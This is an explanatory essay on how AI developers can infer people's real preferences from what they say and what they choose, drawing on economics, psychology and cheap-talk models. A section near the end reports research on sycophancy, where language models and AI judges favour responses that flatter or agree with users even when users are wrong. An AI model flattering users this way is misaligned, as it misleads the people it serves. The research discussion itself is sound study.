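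Conflict can also arise when several people share a helpful machine. Suppose Ana and Ben share the office-supplies robot, which asks each for a value of θ and acts on the average. Ana's true value is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2. If both answer honestly, the average is 0.4 and the robot makes 90 staples, worth 36 to Ana and 72 to Ben. If Ana claims that her value is 1, the average rises to 0.6 and the robot makes 90 paperclips instead, worth 54 to Ana and 18 to Ben. Her exaggeration helps her but lowers their combined total from 108 to 72.

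In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with people who demonstrate their preferences instead of stating them. They simulated two people moving through a small grid while a robot learned from their combined paths. The second person did best by demonstrating her real goal when the two people's goals were similar, but she could do better with a misleading path when their goals were very different. The paper also found that people have less incentive to mislead when they must give something up to do it.

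A listener can still use Bayes' rule to infer a strategic speaker's private preference, but has to replace the assumption that the speaker wants to be understood with an account of what she hopes to gain.

### Preferences that people construct as they answer

A deeper objection is that there may be no private preference to infer. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference while expressing it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) illustrates this with a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

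The classic evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preferences in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between bets and to put a price on each. They later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where one bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

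The reversals seem to happen because choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but the reversals persisted when they controlled for bargaining tactics, among other things, so strategic behaviour doesn't explain them.

This is a problem for anyone trying to recover a private preference. These gamblers seem to have two, one when they choose and another when they set a price, and removing the audience would not settle which preference a system should satisfy.

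Alignment data contains similar inconsistencies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identified people in the PRISM data who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One participant gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Among 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, they judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected a preference that the person had constructed on the spot. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, though. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, about 71% of paired ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other.

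Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the objection further in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that these change as people interact with technology. Asking someone what she wants is therefore an intervention in her preferences. A recommender that repeatedly infers a taste for short videos and supplies them may help create that taste.

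### What is left to infer

One reply is that people do not construct all their preferences on the spot. *Preference change through choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) uses a joke by the comedian Eddie Izzard, in which a polite inquisitor offers heretics "Cake or Death?" People will choose cake however the question is worded. The guest's wish to sleep is nearly as fixed. He lay awake for hours, so he already disliked the noise when he reached the review form. But if he were asked about a mattress he has never tried, he could easily construct a preference on the spot.

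Some experimental evidence also supports this view. Slovic reports that preference reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have discovered what they wanted, but they could equally have learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties.

Even Kanwal and Tran rely on inference. Their mathematical model includes a preference state that the system cannot observe, and a measure of the person's "true experienced well-being" that it has to estimate from behaviour, feedback and language. They add that the system should limit how much it changes the person while it does so.

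I think the best reply is to treat whether someone has a settled view as one more uncertainty. Suppose that 60% of a hotel's guests liked their stay, 20% disliked it and 20% have no settled view. When the owner asks in person for a review, five stars are posted by 95% of those who liked it, 60% of those who disliked it and 80% of those with no settled view. There is then a 67% chance that a guest who posts five stars liked the hotel, a 14% chance that he disliked it and a 19% chance that he has no settled view. The system can allow for that last possibility and still estimate how likely he is to have liked or disliked the hotel.

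Ghafouri and colleagues recommend telling these cases apart by checking whether people's answers stay the same over time and under different wordings, fit with their related attitudes, and predict their actual choices. But consistency over time is not enough to show that a preference is private, since a guest who flatters every owner is also consistent, so it helps to vary the audience too. If the guest reliably gives five stars when the owner asks and three on an anonymous form, social pressure is a likely cause. If he gives five stars and then three on the same anonymous form, with no new experience in between, he may not have a settled view.

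When a person has no settled view, correcting their statement can't reveal one, and the system would do better to help them form one. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys about environmental values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". A booking assistant could do this by asking the guest how much more he would pay for a quiet room, or whether he would accept a longer walk to the station. It would have to choose its questions carefully, because their order and wording could influence the preference he forms.

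## The case for learning from choices instead of words

A booking service could also ignore the guest's reviews and look at which rooms he pays for. If he spends €40 more on a room away from the street, the service doesn't have to work out how much politeness to the owner affected his reviews.

Many AI researchers find this approach natural. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises them for largely assuming, without considering alternatives, that behaviour reveals values. The assumption comes from economics, where it has a more precise form.

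### Samuelson's theory of revealed preference

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson set out to explain purchases without referring to satisfaction, which nobody could measure. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson added a requirement that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, which is that she never reveals the opposite as well. Suppose she buys bundle x at prices p, and a different bundle y at prices q. Then:

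$$p \cdot x \ge p \cdot y \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \cdot x > q \cdot y$$

p · x is the cost of bundle x at prices p. The left side means she could have afforded y when she bought x. The right side means x must have cost more than y when she bought y, since otherwise she would have bought x again.

Suppose a quiet hotel costs €140 a night and a loud one costs €100, and a guest books the quiet one. Quiet is then worth at least €40 a night to him. If the quiet hotel cuts its price to €120 and he books the loud one, no single stable preference explains both choices. An observer can learn this from his bookings without asking him anything.

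Choices are also harder to fake than words, because faking them costs money. Say that quiet is worth v euros to the guest and that looking like a man of taste is worth a. He will pay the extra €40 only if v + a is at least 40. When he books alone on his phone, a is close to zero, so the booking shows that v is at least about 40. When he books for colleagues he wants to impress, a might be 30, so he would pay even if v were only 10. An audience can therefore explain less of a choice when the cost is high and few people are watching.

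The other two speakers make choices in front of large audiences. A low-carbon kiln is better evidence of the cement company's priorities than its promise, but if building the kiln persuades a regulator to postpone a stricter rule, the company may recover the cost even if it built the kiln only for show. The candidate's vote on the council would have real consequences, but the tenants will be watching that too. If she badly wants to be re-elected, her vote may reveal little more about her preferences than her pledge did.

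### What people say they would pay

Economists have mostly measured the gap between words and choices in money. They ask people what they would pay for something, compare the answers with what people pay when the money is real, and call the difference hypothetical bias. It became a practical problem after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when lawyers needed to put a price on damage to Alaska's wildlife and coast.

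The size of the gap depends heavily on which experiments one counts. A 2001 analysis of 29 experiments found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies. People in those studies said they would spend almost twice what they did spend, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). Hu thinks even this could be too low, because the "real" purchases usually took place in something like a classroom laid out as a shop. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of only 21% across 77 studies, but it excluded public goods such as clean rivers, which people may feel they ought to value.

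Another of Schmidt and Bijmolt's findings matters for AI. Direct questions such as "What would you pay?" gave more accurate answers than hypothetical choices among products with different features and prices, although marketing researchers often assume the opposite. For everyday goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that direct questions overstate what people will really pay by 9%, and hypothetical choices by 19%. For specialty goods, the figures are 28% and 40%.

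An answer does not become more reliable just because it takes the form of a choice. When a rater picks one of two chatbot responses, usually nothing happens to her as a result, so her pick is closer to a survey answer than to a purchase. Developers who describe such picks as behaviour overstate how reliable they are.

### Carson and Groves on questions that matter

The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves think that "hypothetical bias" is a muddled idea that has done a lot of damage. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), they call a survey question consequential if respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about, and inconsequential otherwise. Economic theory predicts nothing about answers to inconsequential questions, because every answer leaves the respondent equally well off. Experimenters who tell subjects that nothing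 will come of their answers are asking inconsequential questions. Carson and Groves regard the results as useless for judging a survey that a government commissions to help it make a decision.

When people's answers can affect a decision, they have a reason to answer strategically. Whether the best strategy is to tell the truth depends on the question's format. Suppose a city asks residents whether it should build a park and tax every household €50 to pay for it. A resident's answer can only raise or lower the chance of getting the park at that price. He does best by saying yes if the park is worth €70 to him and no if it is worth €30, so his best strategy is to answer honestly, whatever he expects his neighbours to say.

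Adding a third option can give people a reason not to choose their favorite. Suppose a city asks residents whether to turn an empty lot into a park, turn it into a car park, or leave it empty, and one resident likes the park best and the car park least. If he thinks that the park has little support and the car park might win, he should choose to leave the lot empty. Anyone who took his answer literally would conclude that he didn't want a park.

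Voluntary payment causes a different problem. Suppose restoring a wetland is worth €50 to a resident. When a charity's survey asks what he would give, he says €100, because a large total might persuade the charity to go ahead. When the appeal arrives, he gives €10 and hopes that others will cover the rest. Carson and Groves ask why anyone would measure the survey's error against a donation that itself understates the value. This seems to me their most important point, because it shows that a real payment can be as strategic as a statement.

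Their account fits a fair amount of evidence. Polls taken close to an election predict votes well, while surveys exaggerate donations and purchases of new products, as the theory implies. In *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012), Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau ran a field experiment with stakes ranging from binding payments to decisions with no direct financial consequences. Their results suggest that people can answer truthfully if they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. According to Crane, Penn and Hu's analysis found that stressing that answers mattered cut the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%.

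Asking people how certain they were of their answers cut the gap by 99%, and warning them that respondents tend to exaggerate cut it by 41%. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that people answered more honestly. Carson and Groves point out that researchers tend to count anything that lowers the stated amounts as a success. A respondent who hears that other people lie in such surveys may conclude that the product disappoints buyers, or that his neighbours won't pay their share, and lower his answer for that reason.

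Even people who believe that a survey matters may not answer it truthfully. Sun argues in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* that people who expect a survey to influence policy but doubt that the government will deliver the policy have a reason to understate its value to them. Analysts often discard such answers as protests.

Carson and Groves's theory suggests that AI developers can learn people's preferences from their statements as well as their choices, if a statement affects what the speaker gets and the format rewards honesty. The second condition is hard to meet. Ranking four responses, for example, involves more than two options, so telling people that their rankings will shape a model could make some of them less honest.

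### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Even someone who doesn't want to mislead anyone may find a preference easier to show than to describe. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 US adults. Each subject first chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had at least a minute to write it and could see their earlier choices on screen. They then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's first 13 choices and another copy that subject's prompt, and counted how many of the later choices each copy predicted correctly.

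| What Claude received | Later choices it predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65 |
| Two easy choices | 68 |
| The subject's written prompt | 71 |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73 |
| All 13 choices | 74 |

Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions. Easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, were less informative because nearly everyone answered them the same way.

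The three-point advantage for choices is statistically solid but small. Claude could predict 65% of choices knowing nothing about the person. Seeing the prompt the person wrote added six points, and seeing 13 of their choices instead added nine, so people's own words carried about two thirds as much useful information as their choices. Much of the remaining gap seems to have come from how people wrote their prompts. Prompts written by Claude were over six times as long (1,546 characters on average, against 239) and predicted about as well as the choices.

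Some people gained more than others from showing their preferences through choices instead of describing them. For example, a person might choose between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice divides every probability in the first by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, a person should take the $30 option both times or neither time, but many people switch. Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this general kind per subject. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the prompt by 4.1 points and the accuracy of the choices by 2.6, perhaps because such preferences are hard to put into words.

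Choices predicted better than prompts for 46% of subjects, prompts predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The subjects couldn't tell which group they were in. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

Participants in this experiment had no motive to posture. They were writing instructions to a machine, and a misleading prompt could cost them money because the agent's choices might determine their bonus. The study therefore measures how hard it is to express a preference. It does not estimate how much people distort their preferences for an audience, and Ellis and Huang leave social desirability to future research. They note that when stated and revealed preferences diverge for such reasons, it may be unclear which are the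 true ones.

An AI system given both a person's words and their choices must still act when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang gave models the prompt and the choices together, and looked at cases where they pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Developers may therefore be determining through their training methods whether models favor words or choices, whether or not they mean to.

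### Learning opinions from advertisements

Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, tried to learn people's opinions from behaviour on a far larger scale. They collected about 1.5 million advertisements from a public library run by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The library shows the breakdown of each advertisement's audience by state, age and gender. The researchers adjusted these figures for the size of each group and treated the results as a measure of interest.

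They first checked whether groups that behave similarly also hold similar opinions. For each pair of groups, they measured the similarity of the groups' advertising figures and of their answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The correlation between the two measures was 0.87 across pairs of regions and 0.65 across pairs of age and gender groups, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both correlations are high, but they are between groups, so they don't show that one person's clicks predict that person's views. Neighbouring states, for example, may see similar advertisements and hold similar opinions because they have similar incomes and religions.

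Bhattacharyya and colleagues then fine-tuned several of Meta's Llama models on tasks built from the advertisements, such as guessing which group an advertisement appealed to or rewriting it for a different one. They tested the models on 14,554 Pew questions and scored how closely each model's answers matched the public's, with 100 as a perfect match. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 85.8, compared with 81.2 for the ordinary chat version, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.7, compared with 85.1. The improvement is surprising because under a third of the survey topics overlapped with the advertisements' topics.

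It is unclear, though, whose choices the models learned from. An advertisement for hiking boots might reach many young men in Oregon because they like hiking, because the manufacturer paid to target them, or because Meta's software predicted that they would click. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that targeting affects who sees an advertisement, but they adjust only for population. The figures may reflect advertisers' beliefs about young Oregonians as much as young Oregonians' own preferences.

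Most of the tests also treated survey answers as correct, as Czolgowski and Iyasele's did, so a model that had learned from behaviour what people really do would lose marks wherever people overstate what they do in surveys. The results are good evidence that behavioural data can help a model predict survey answers, but they cannot show that such data get closer to what people privately want, which is the reason for preferring choices.

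### Habit, temptation and constraint

Applying Samuelson's theory requires knowing what else the chooser could have had. If the guest books the loud hotel because his employer won't pay more than €110, or because the quiet one is full, the booking reveals nothing about how he feels about noise. Booking records rarely include the rooms he couldn't have. He might also rebook the same hotel out of habit, without looking at any others. And people sometimes choose with the observer in mind, as when users change what they click to train a recommendation algorithm.

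Temptation is harder to deal with, because the chooser has real alternatives and still picks something he doesn't want on reflection. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2024), giving the user an impulsive side and a side that plans ahead. While the impulsive side wants the next item in a feed, the user keeps going, whatever the planning side would prefer. The planning side decides only when the impulse lapses or when the user is choosing whether to open the app.

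An invented example shows how inferring preferences from viewing can go wrong. A woman opens an app for one video that is worth 10 to her, then watches five more on impulse, each of which loses her 1 in wasted time. She comes out 5 ahead. The platform makes its feed more gripping, so she now watches nine extra videos and comes out only 1 ahead. Her viewing has risen from six videos to ten, so a platform that treats viewing as preference will count the change as a success. It makes the feed more gripping again, and she watches twelve extra videos. She is now 2 worse off than if she had never opened the app, so she deletes it.

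In Kleinberg and co-authors' model, even a well-meaning platform can make this mistake. Always aiming for less viewing wouldn't fix the problem, because people also stay longer when the content is better. The platform has to know why they stayed, which viewing figures alone don't show. One obvious way to find out is to ask them, but that brings back all the problems with relying on what people say.

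### Whether votes reward flattery

Temptation might also affect the choices that AI developers use most, people's picks between two responses. Language models are prone to sycophancy, agreeing with users when they should correct them. A common explanation is that people pick answers that agree with them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three sets of votes. In HH-RLHF, paid workers imagined that they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four responses, in a project designed to study differences in values. The researchers had a language model rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's claims and judge whether those claims were valid. In a check of 299 examples, the model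 agreed with the majority of human judges on 92%.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable (%) | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Preferred response was less agreeable (%) | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Gap (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

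Voters modestly favored responses that agreed with the user, but in all three datasets the most common result was a tie. Much of this preference is also reasonable, because when a user is right about a fact, the response that agrees is usually the better one. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery.

The bottom row is more worrying. Suppose a man insists that he was right to read his partner's messages. If Chatbot Arena is a guide, voters will often favour the response that takes his side. These voters were judging answers to their own questions, so many may have been voting for reassurance they wanted. In Community Alignment, voters leaned slightly the other way. They may dislike flattery more, or they may have felt that they should choose the sterner answer in a study of values, but the votes don't show which.

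Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the votes without training a model on them, so they don't show how much sycophancy the votes produce. Even votes for appropriate agreement could do harm if a reward model learned from them to reward agreement itself. AI judges may favor flattery more than human judges do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote responses so that the two in each pair differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

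### Rules that people want for everyone

Some choices mislead even when the chooser is well informed and free of temptation. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans what a self-driving car should do if it could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. About three quarters thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They liked the idea of other people buying cars that would make this sacrifice, but preferred a car that would protect its passengers for themselves. They were also much less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required the sacrifice.

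Nobody in these surveys bought a car, so the answers about buying were stated preferences too, and they don't show that the moral answers were posturing. The two sets of answers are also consistent. A person can think that everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, and still not want to be one of the few whose car would sacrifice her. A developer who learned only from purchases would build cars to protect their owners, even though most of those owners might think it wrong for all cars to work that way.

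The cement company might be in the same position. If cutting emissions adds €10 to the price of a tonne of cement and its rivals do nothing, the company loses customers. So its managers may spend little on new kilns yet sincerely support a law that makes every producer cut emissions. Their spending shows what they will do under the present rules, but it is poor evidence of which rules they want.

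A defender of choices can reply that purchases are the wrong choices to use here. Carson and Groves note that economists have treated voting as a form of economic behaviour since the 1940s, and nobody else can see how a person votes on a rule in a secret ballot. But ballots are rare, and each one conveys very little. A vote for the €50 park shows that a resident thinks it is worth at least €50 to him, but not whether he would have paid €60 or preferred a library.

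## What a listener can learn from a speaker with a stake in the outcome

Purchases and ballots leave out so many preferences that developers will keep relying on statements, many of them from people who want to influence the result. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of how much a listener can learn from such people. It covers cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody, and can't be verified.

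Suppose a housing officer has inspected an estate and knows what share of the city's repair fund it needs. Call that share t. The mayor knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The officer sends a message, and the mayor then spends a share a on the estate. The mayor wants a to equal t. The officer wants it to equal t + b, where b is a positive number that both of them know. Each loses the square of the gap between what happens and what they want:

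$$\text{mayor's loss} = (a - t)^2 \qquad \text{officer's loss} = (a - t - b)^2$$

So they agree that a needier estate should get more, but they always differ by the same amount, b, on how much it should get. If b is 0.05 and the estate needs 40% of the fund, the officer would like it to get 45%.

The hidden number could also be the strength of a preference. If the city ranks repairs by how strongly tenants want them, each tenant knows how strongly she wants hers and would like the city to treat her wish as a little stronger than it is.

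### Why exact reports unravel

If the mayor trusts the officer to report t exactly, then when t is 0.40 the officer can get the 0.45 she wants by reporting 0.45, so she does. The mayor works this out and subtracts 0.05. The officer then reports 0.50, and the mayor subtracts 0.10. These adjustments never end, because the officer loses nothing by reporting a bigger number. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same temptation in an adviser who always favours lower interest rates. He tells the central bank that inflation isn't a problem, rather than that he likes low rates.

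Communication can always fail completely. If the mayor ignores the officer, the officer has no reason to choose her words with care, and if her words are unrelated to t, the mayor is right to ignore them. The mayor then spends 0.5 regardless of what the estate needs, and her average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

Vague messages can do better. Suppose the officer reveals only which of several ranges contains t, and the mayor spends the midpoint of that range. For this to be stable, an officer whose t falls exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two midpoints. Otherwise officers just to one side of the boundary would send the wrong message. If three neighbouring cutpoints are t₀, t₁ and t₂, the boundary officer's ideal, t₁ + b, has to lie halfway between the midpoints:

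$$t_1 + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_0 + t_1}{2} + \frac{t_1 + t_2}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_2 - t_1 = (t_1 - t_0) + 4b$$

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. When b is 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three ranges fill the scale if the lowest is 0.133 long. Four won't fit, because they would take up 1.2 even if the lowest had no length.

| What the officer says | What it means about t | What the mayor spends |
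|---|---|---|
| "It needs a little" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "It needs a fair amount" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "It needs a lot" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An officer at the first cutpoint wants 0.183, which is 0.117 from both 0.067 and 0.300, so she has no reason to prefer either message. The mayor's average squared error is 0.0159, less than a fifth of what it would be without a message.

The ranges widen towards the top because the officer would like to exaggerate in that direction. "It needs a lot" is believable only if it is vague. "It needs a little" goes against the officer's interest, so the mayor can treat it as a fairly precise claim.

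As b grows, fewer ranges are possible. Two are possible only if b is below 0.25. Above that, the officer can convey nothing, even though she and the mayor still agree that needier estates should get more. Both would be better off on average if she could commit to telling the truth.

Even when three ranges are possible, the officer and the mayor may not use them. When b is 0.05, there is also a stable arrangement with two ranges, where the mayor's error is 0.0233, and another where she ignores everything the officer says. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the officer has inspected the estate, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to Crawford and Sobel's paper, found incorrect statements in the proof that such arrangements exist, but the theorem is correct.

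### Literal reading as delegation

The mayor in this model is sophisticated, meaning that she knows what the officer wants and draws every inference she can. Surprisingly, a more naive mayor can do much better.

Suppose the mayor takes reports literally, the officer knows it, and the scale allows reports above 1. The officer reports t + 0.05, and the mayor spends that amount. Her squared error is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the sophisticated mayor's.

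A mayor who takes the officer's advice literally has in effect let the officer decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a manager does better by deliberately delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. In the repair example, the mayor's loss from delegating is b². That is smaller than the loss under cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys any information, and smaller than the loss from ignoring the officer as long as b is below about 0.29.

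Now suppose that the mayor subtracts 0.05 from the report while the officer still thinks the mayor takes reports literally. The officer reports t + 0.05, the mayor spends exactly t, and there is no error. If the officer finds out, she reports t + 0.10 instead, and the mayor is back to spending 0.05 too much.

| How the mayor treats the report | Does the officer know? | Officer's report | Average squared error |
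|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Yes | Anything | 0.0833 |
| Draws every inference | Yes | One of three ranges | 0.0159 |
| Takes it literally | Yes | t + 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Subtracts 0.05 | Yes | t + 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| Subtracts 0.05 | No | t + 0.05 | 0 |

The literal mayor learns more than the sophisticated one because she never uses a report against the officer, so the officer has no reason to make it vague. A sophisticated mayor might promise the same, but after hearing 0.45 she would be tempted to spend 0.40, and the officer knows that. An AI developer could make the promise more credible by publishing a fixed rule for how its system treats reports, but the commitment would last only until the next version.

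### Choosing between literal reading and correction

For a system that learns from statements, the most important question is whether the speakers were responding to the system. People who wrote reviews or speeches before it existed were not, so the system is like the mayor who subtracts unnoticed. It doesn't need a precise estimate of the exaggeration. If the true exaggeration is b and the system subtracts d, its squared error is (b − d)², which is smaller than the literal reader's b² whenever d is between zero and 2b. For example, if the officer exaggerates by 0.05, subtracting any amount less than 0.10 reduces the error, but if she was honest, any subtraction increases it.

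Such a system can still recover only what the speaker put into the message. Suppose the officer told a sophisticated mayor, "It needs a lot". A model that reads the minutes years later can learn only that t was between 0.467 and 1, and no correction will narrow that range. How much an eavesdropper can learn depends partly on how suspicious the original audience was.

Speakers who know about a fixed correction can add it back to their reports. On a scale with an upper limit, the correction can also make the system much less accurate. Suppose reports cannot exceed 1 and everyone knows that the system subtracts 0.3. An officer whose estate needs 0.5 reports 0.85 and gets the 0.55 she wants. But officers whose estates need more than 0.65 cannot report a number high enough to get what they want, so they all report 1 and get 0.7. The average squared error rises to about 0.011, over four times the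 literal reader's.

If speakers know the rule, literal reading is therefore reasonable when their interests are close to the listener's but poor when they are far apart. At b = 0.5, a literal reader on an open-ended scale has a squared error of 0.25, three times the error from ignoring the speaker.

### When lying has a price

Exaggeration has no natural limit in the cheap-talk model because the size of a lie doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff. In practice, liars may feel guilty, spend effort on faking evidence, or risk a penalty if someone checks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a loss from lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. In its main example, a speaker who reports m when the truth is t loses k(m − t)², where a larger k means a greater loss for the same lie.

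Each further bit of exaggeration now costs more than the one before. Suppose that raising the report by a small amount raises the mayor's estimate by the same amount. The officer's marginal gain is then 2b and her marginal cost is 2k(m − t), so she stops when

$$m - t = \frac{b}{k}$$

When b is 0.05 and k is 1, the officer exaggerates by about 0.05 over most of the scale, and by less near the bottom. The mayor expects this and subtracts it, so the officer gains nothing from exaggerating. But she would do worse if she stopped, because the mayor would take an honest 0.40 to mean about 0.35.

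If k is only 0.25, the exaggeration approaches 0.20, and the mayor can still subtract it. So the size of a distortion is a poor guide to how much information the listener loses, because a listener who knows how much the speaker exaggerates can correct for it.

The exception is the top of the scale. If reports can't exceed 1, officers with very needy estates run out of room to exaggerate, so they all report 1 and the mayor can't tell them apart. With k at 1, this happens when t is above about 0.93, and the mayor's average squared error is roughly 0.00003. With k at 0.25, it happens above about 0.80, and the error is roughly 0.0007. Both errors are far below the 0.0159 for cheap talk, and below the 0.0025 for delegation. Kartik finds that once k is at least 0.25, listening beats delegating for every b he considers.

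He also considers a version in which speakers always want to seem as high on the scale as possible and can stay silent without penalty. The listener then treats silent speakers as though they were at the bottom of the scale. As the penalty for lying becomes prohibitive, nearly everyone reveals the truth, because staying silent would make them look worse than they are. This is one argument for auditing claims instead of trying to decode them.

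### Credulous listeners

Exaggeration also settles down if some listeners believe everything they hear. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, considered a speaker who can lie for free to a mixed audience, such as a financial analyst who recommends a stock to the whole market. A share α of the audience takes her literally, while the rest know what she is doing. She cares about the average response, and she wants it to be t + b. If the sophisticated listeners work out t, she needs a report m that satisfies

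$$(1 - \alpha)\,t + \alpha\,m = t + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = t + \frac{b}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a speaker wants her audience's average estimate to be 0.05 above the truth (b = 0.05), and one listener in five is credulous. She exaggerates by 0.25. The sophisticated listeners subtract 0.25 and arrive at the truth. The credulous ones overshoot by 0.25, five times b, which raises the average by the 0.05 she wanted. Kartik and colleagues see this as a case for rules that separate a bank's analysts from its dealmakers, since these would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones.

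The speaker exaggerates more when fewer listeners are credulous. If only one listener in twenty is credulous, the speaker has to exaggerate by 1.00 to move the average by 0.05. An AI system that takes analysts' reports literally would be a credulous listener. If its developers taught it to decode the reports, it would stop being misled, but anyone who still took them literally would face greater exaggeration.

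The result requires a scale with no upper limit. A stock-price forecast comes close, but a star rating plainly does not.

### Speakers who care about their image to different degrees

A listener can correct for exaggeration by subtracting the same amount from every statement only if everyone exaggerates by a similar amount. Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, shows what happens when the amounts differ. People in his model have a private opinion on a numbered scale and publicly state a number. They are worse off if they misstate their opinion, but they gain esteem if the audience concludes that they hold the approved view.

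If everyone cares equally about esteem and the scale has some room at the top, people can all exaggerate without losing information. But any exaggeration loses some information if they care to sufficiently different degrees.

Suppose half the people at a meeting privately rate their support for rent caps at 4 out of 10, and the other half at 6. If everyone adds 2 to impress the tenants, people say 6 or 8, and a listener can recover every opinion by subtracting 2. Now suppose only half of each group adds 2 and the rest are honest. A quarter of the people say 4, half say 6 and a quarter say 8. Someone who says 6 is equally likely to be an honest 6 or an exaggerating 4, so the listener can no longer tell what half the people think, even though there is half as much exaggeration as before.

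Braghieri calls this scrambling and notes that it is closely related to a mechanism in Frankel and Kartik's work on manipulable data. He distinguishes it from pooling, where people with different opinions all retreat to the same acceptable statement. Pooling obscures the differences between people but never reverses their order, whereas scrambling can make someone at 5 who exaggerates by 2 seem keener than an honest 6. In Braghieri's experiment, students' public answers were less informative than their private ones. In principle, public answers can also be more informative, since people who use the words of a scale differently may happen to exaggerate in ways that cancel out those differences.

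A developer who wants only the average opinion is in a better position. At the meeting where half the people exaggerate, the average statement is 6 and the average exaggeration is 1, so the average opinion is 5. But this works only if the developer knows the average exaggeration, which may change from year to year. Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, examine this problem for a policymaker who observes contributions to a public good. Making contributions visible encourages people to give more but makes the total less informative about what they value. If public support for rent caps rises by a point, private support may have risen, or opposing them may have become more embarrassing. Ali and Bénabou conclude that a fast-changing society should generally allow more privacy than a static one.

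### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

The officer distorts her report because she wants something different from what the mayor wants. Morris (2001) argues in *Political Correctness* that an adviser who wants exactly what her listener wants may also mislead him. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is the wrong way to address racism. If she tells a policymaker this, he will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, only so that he will listen to her later.

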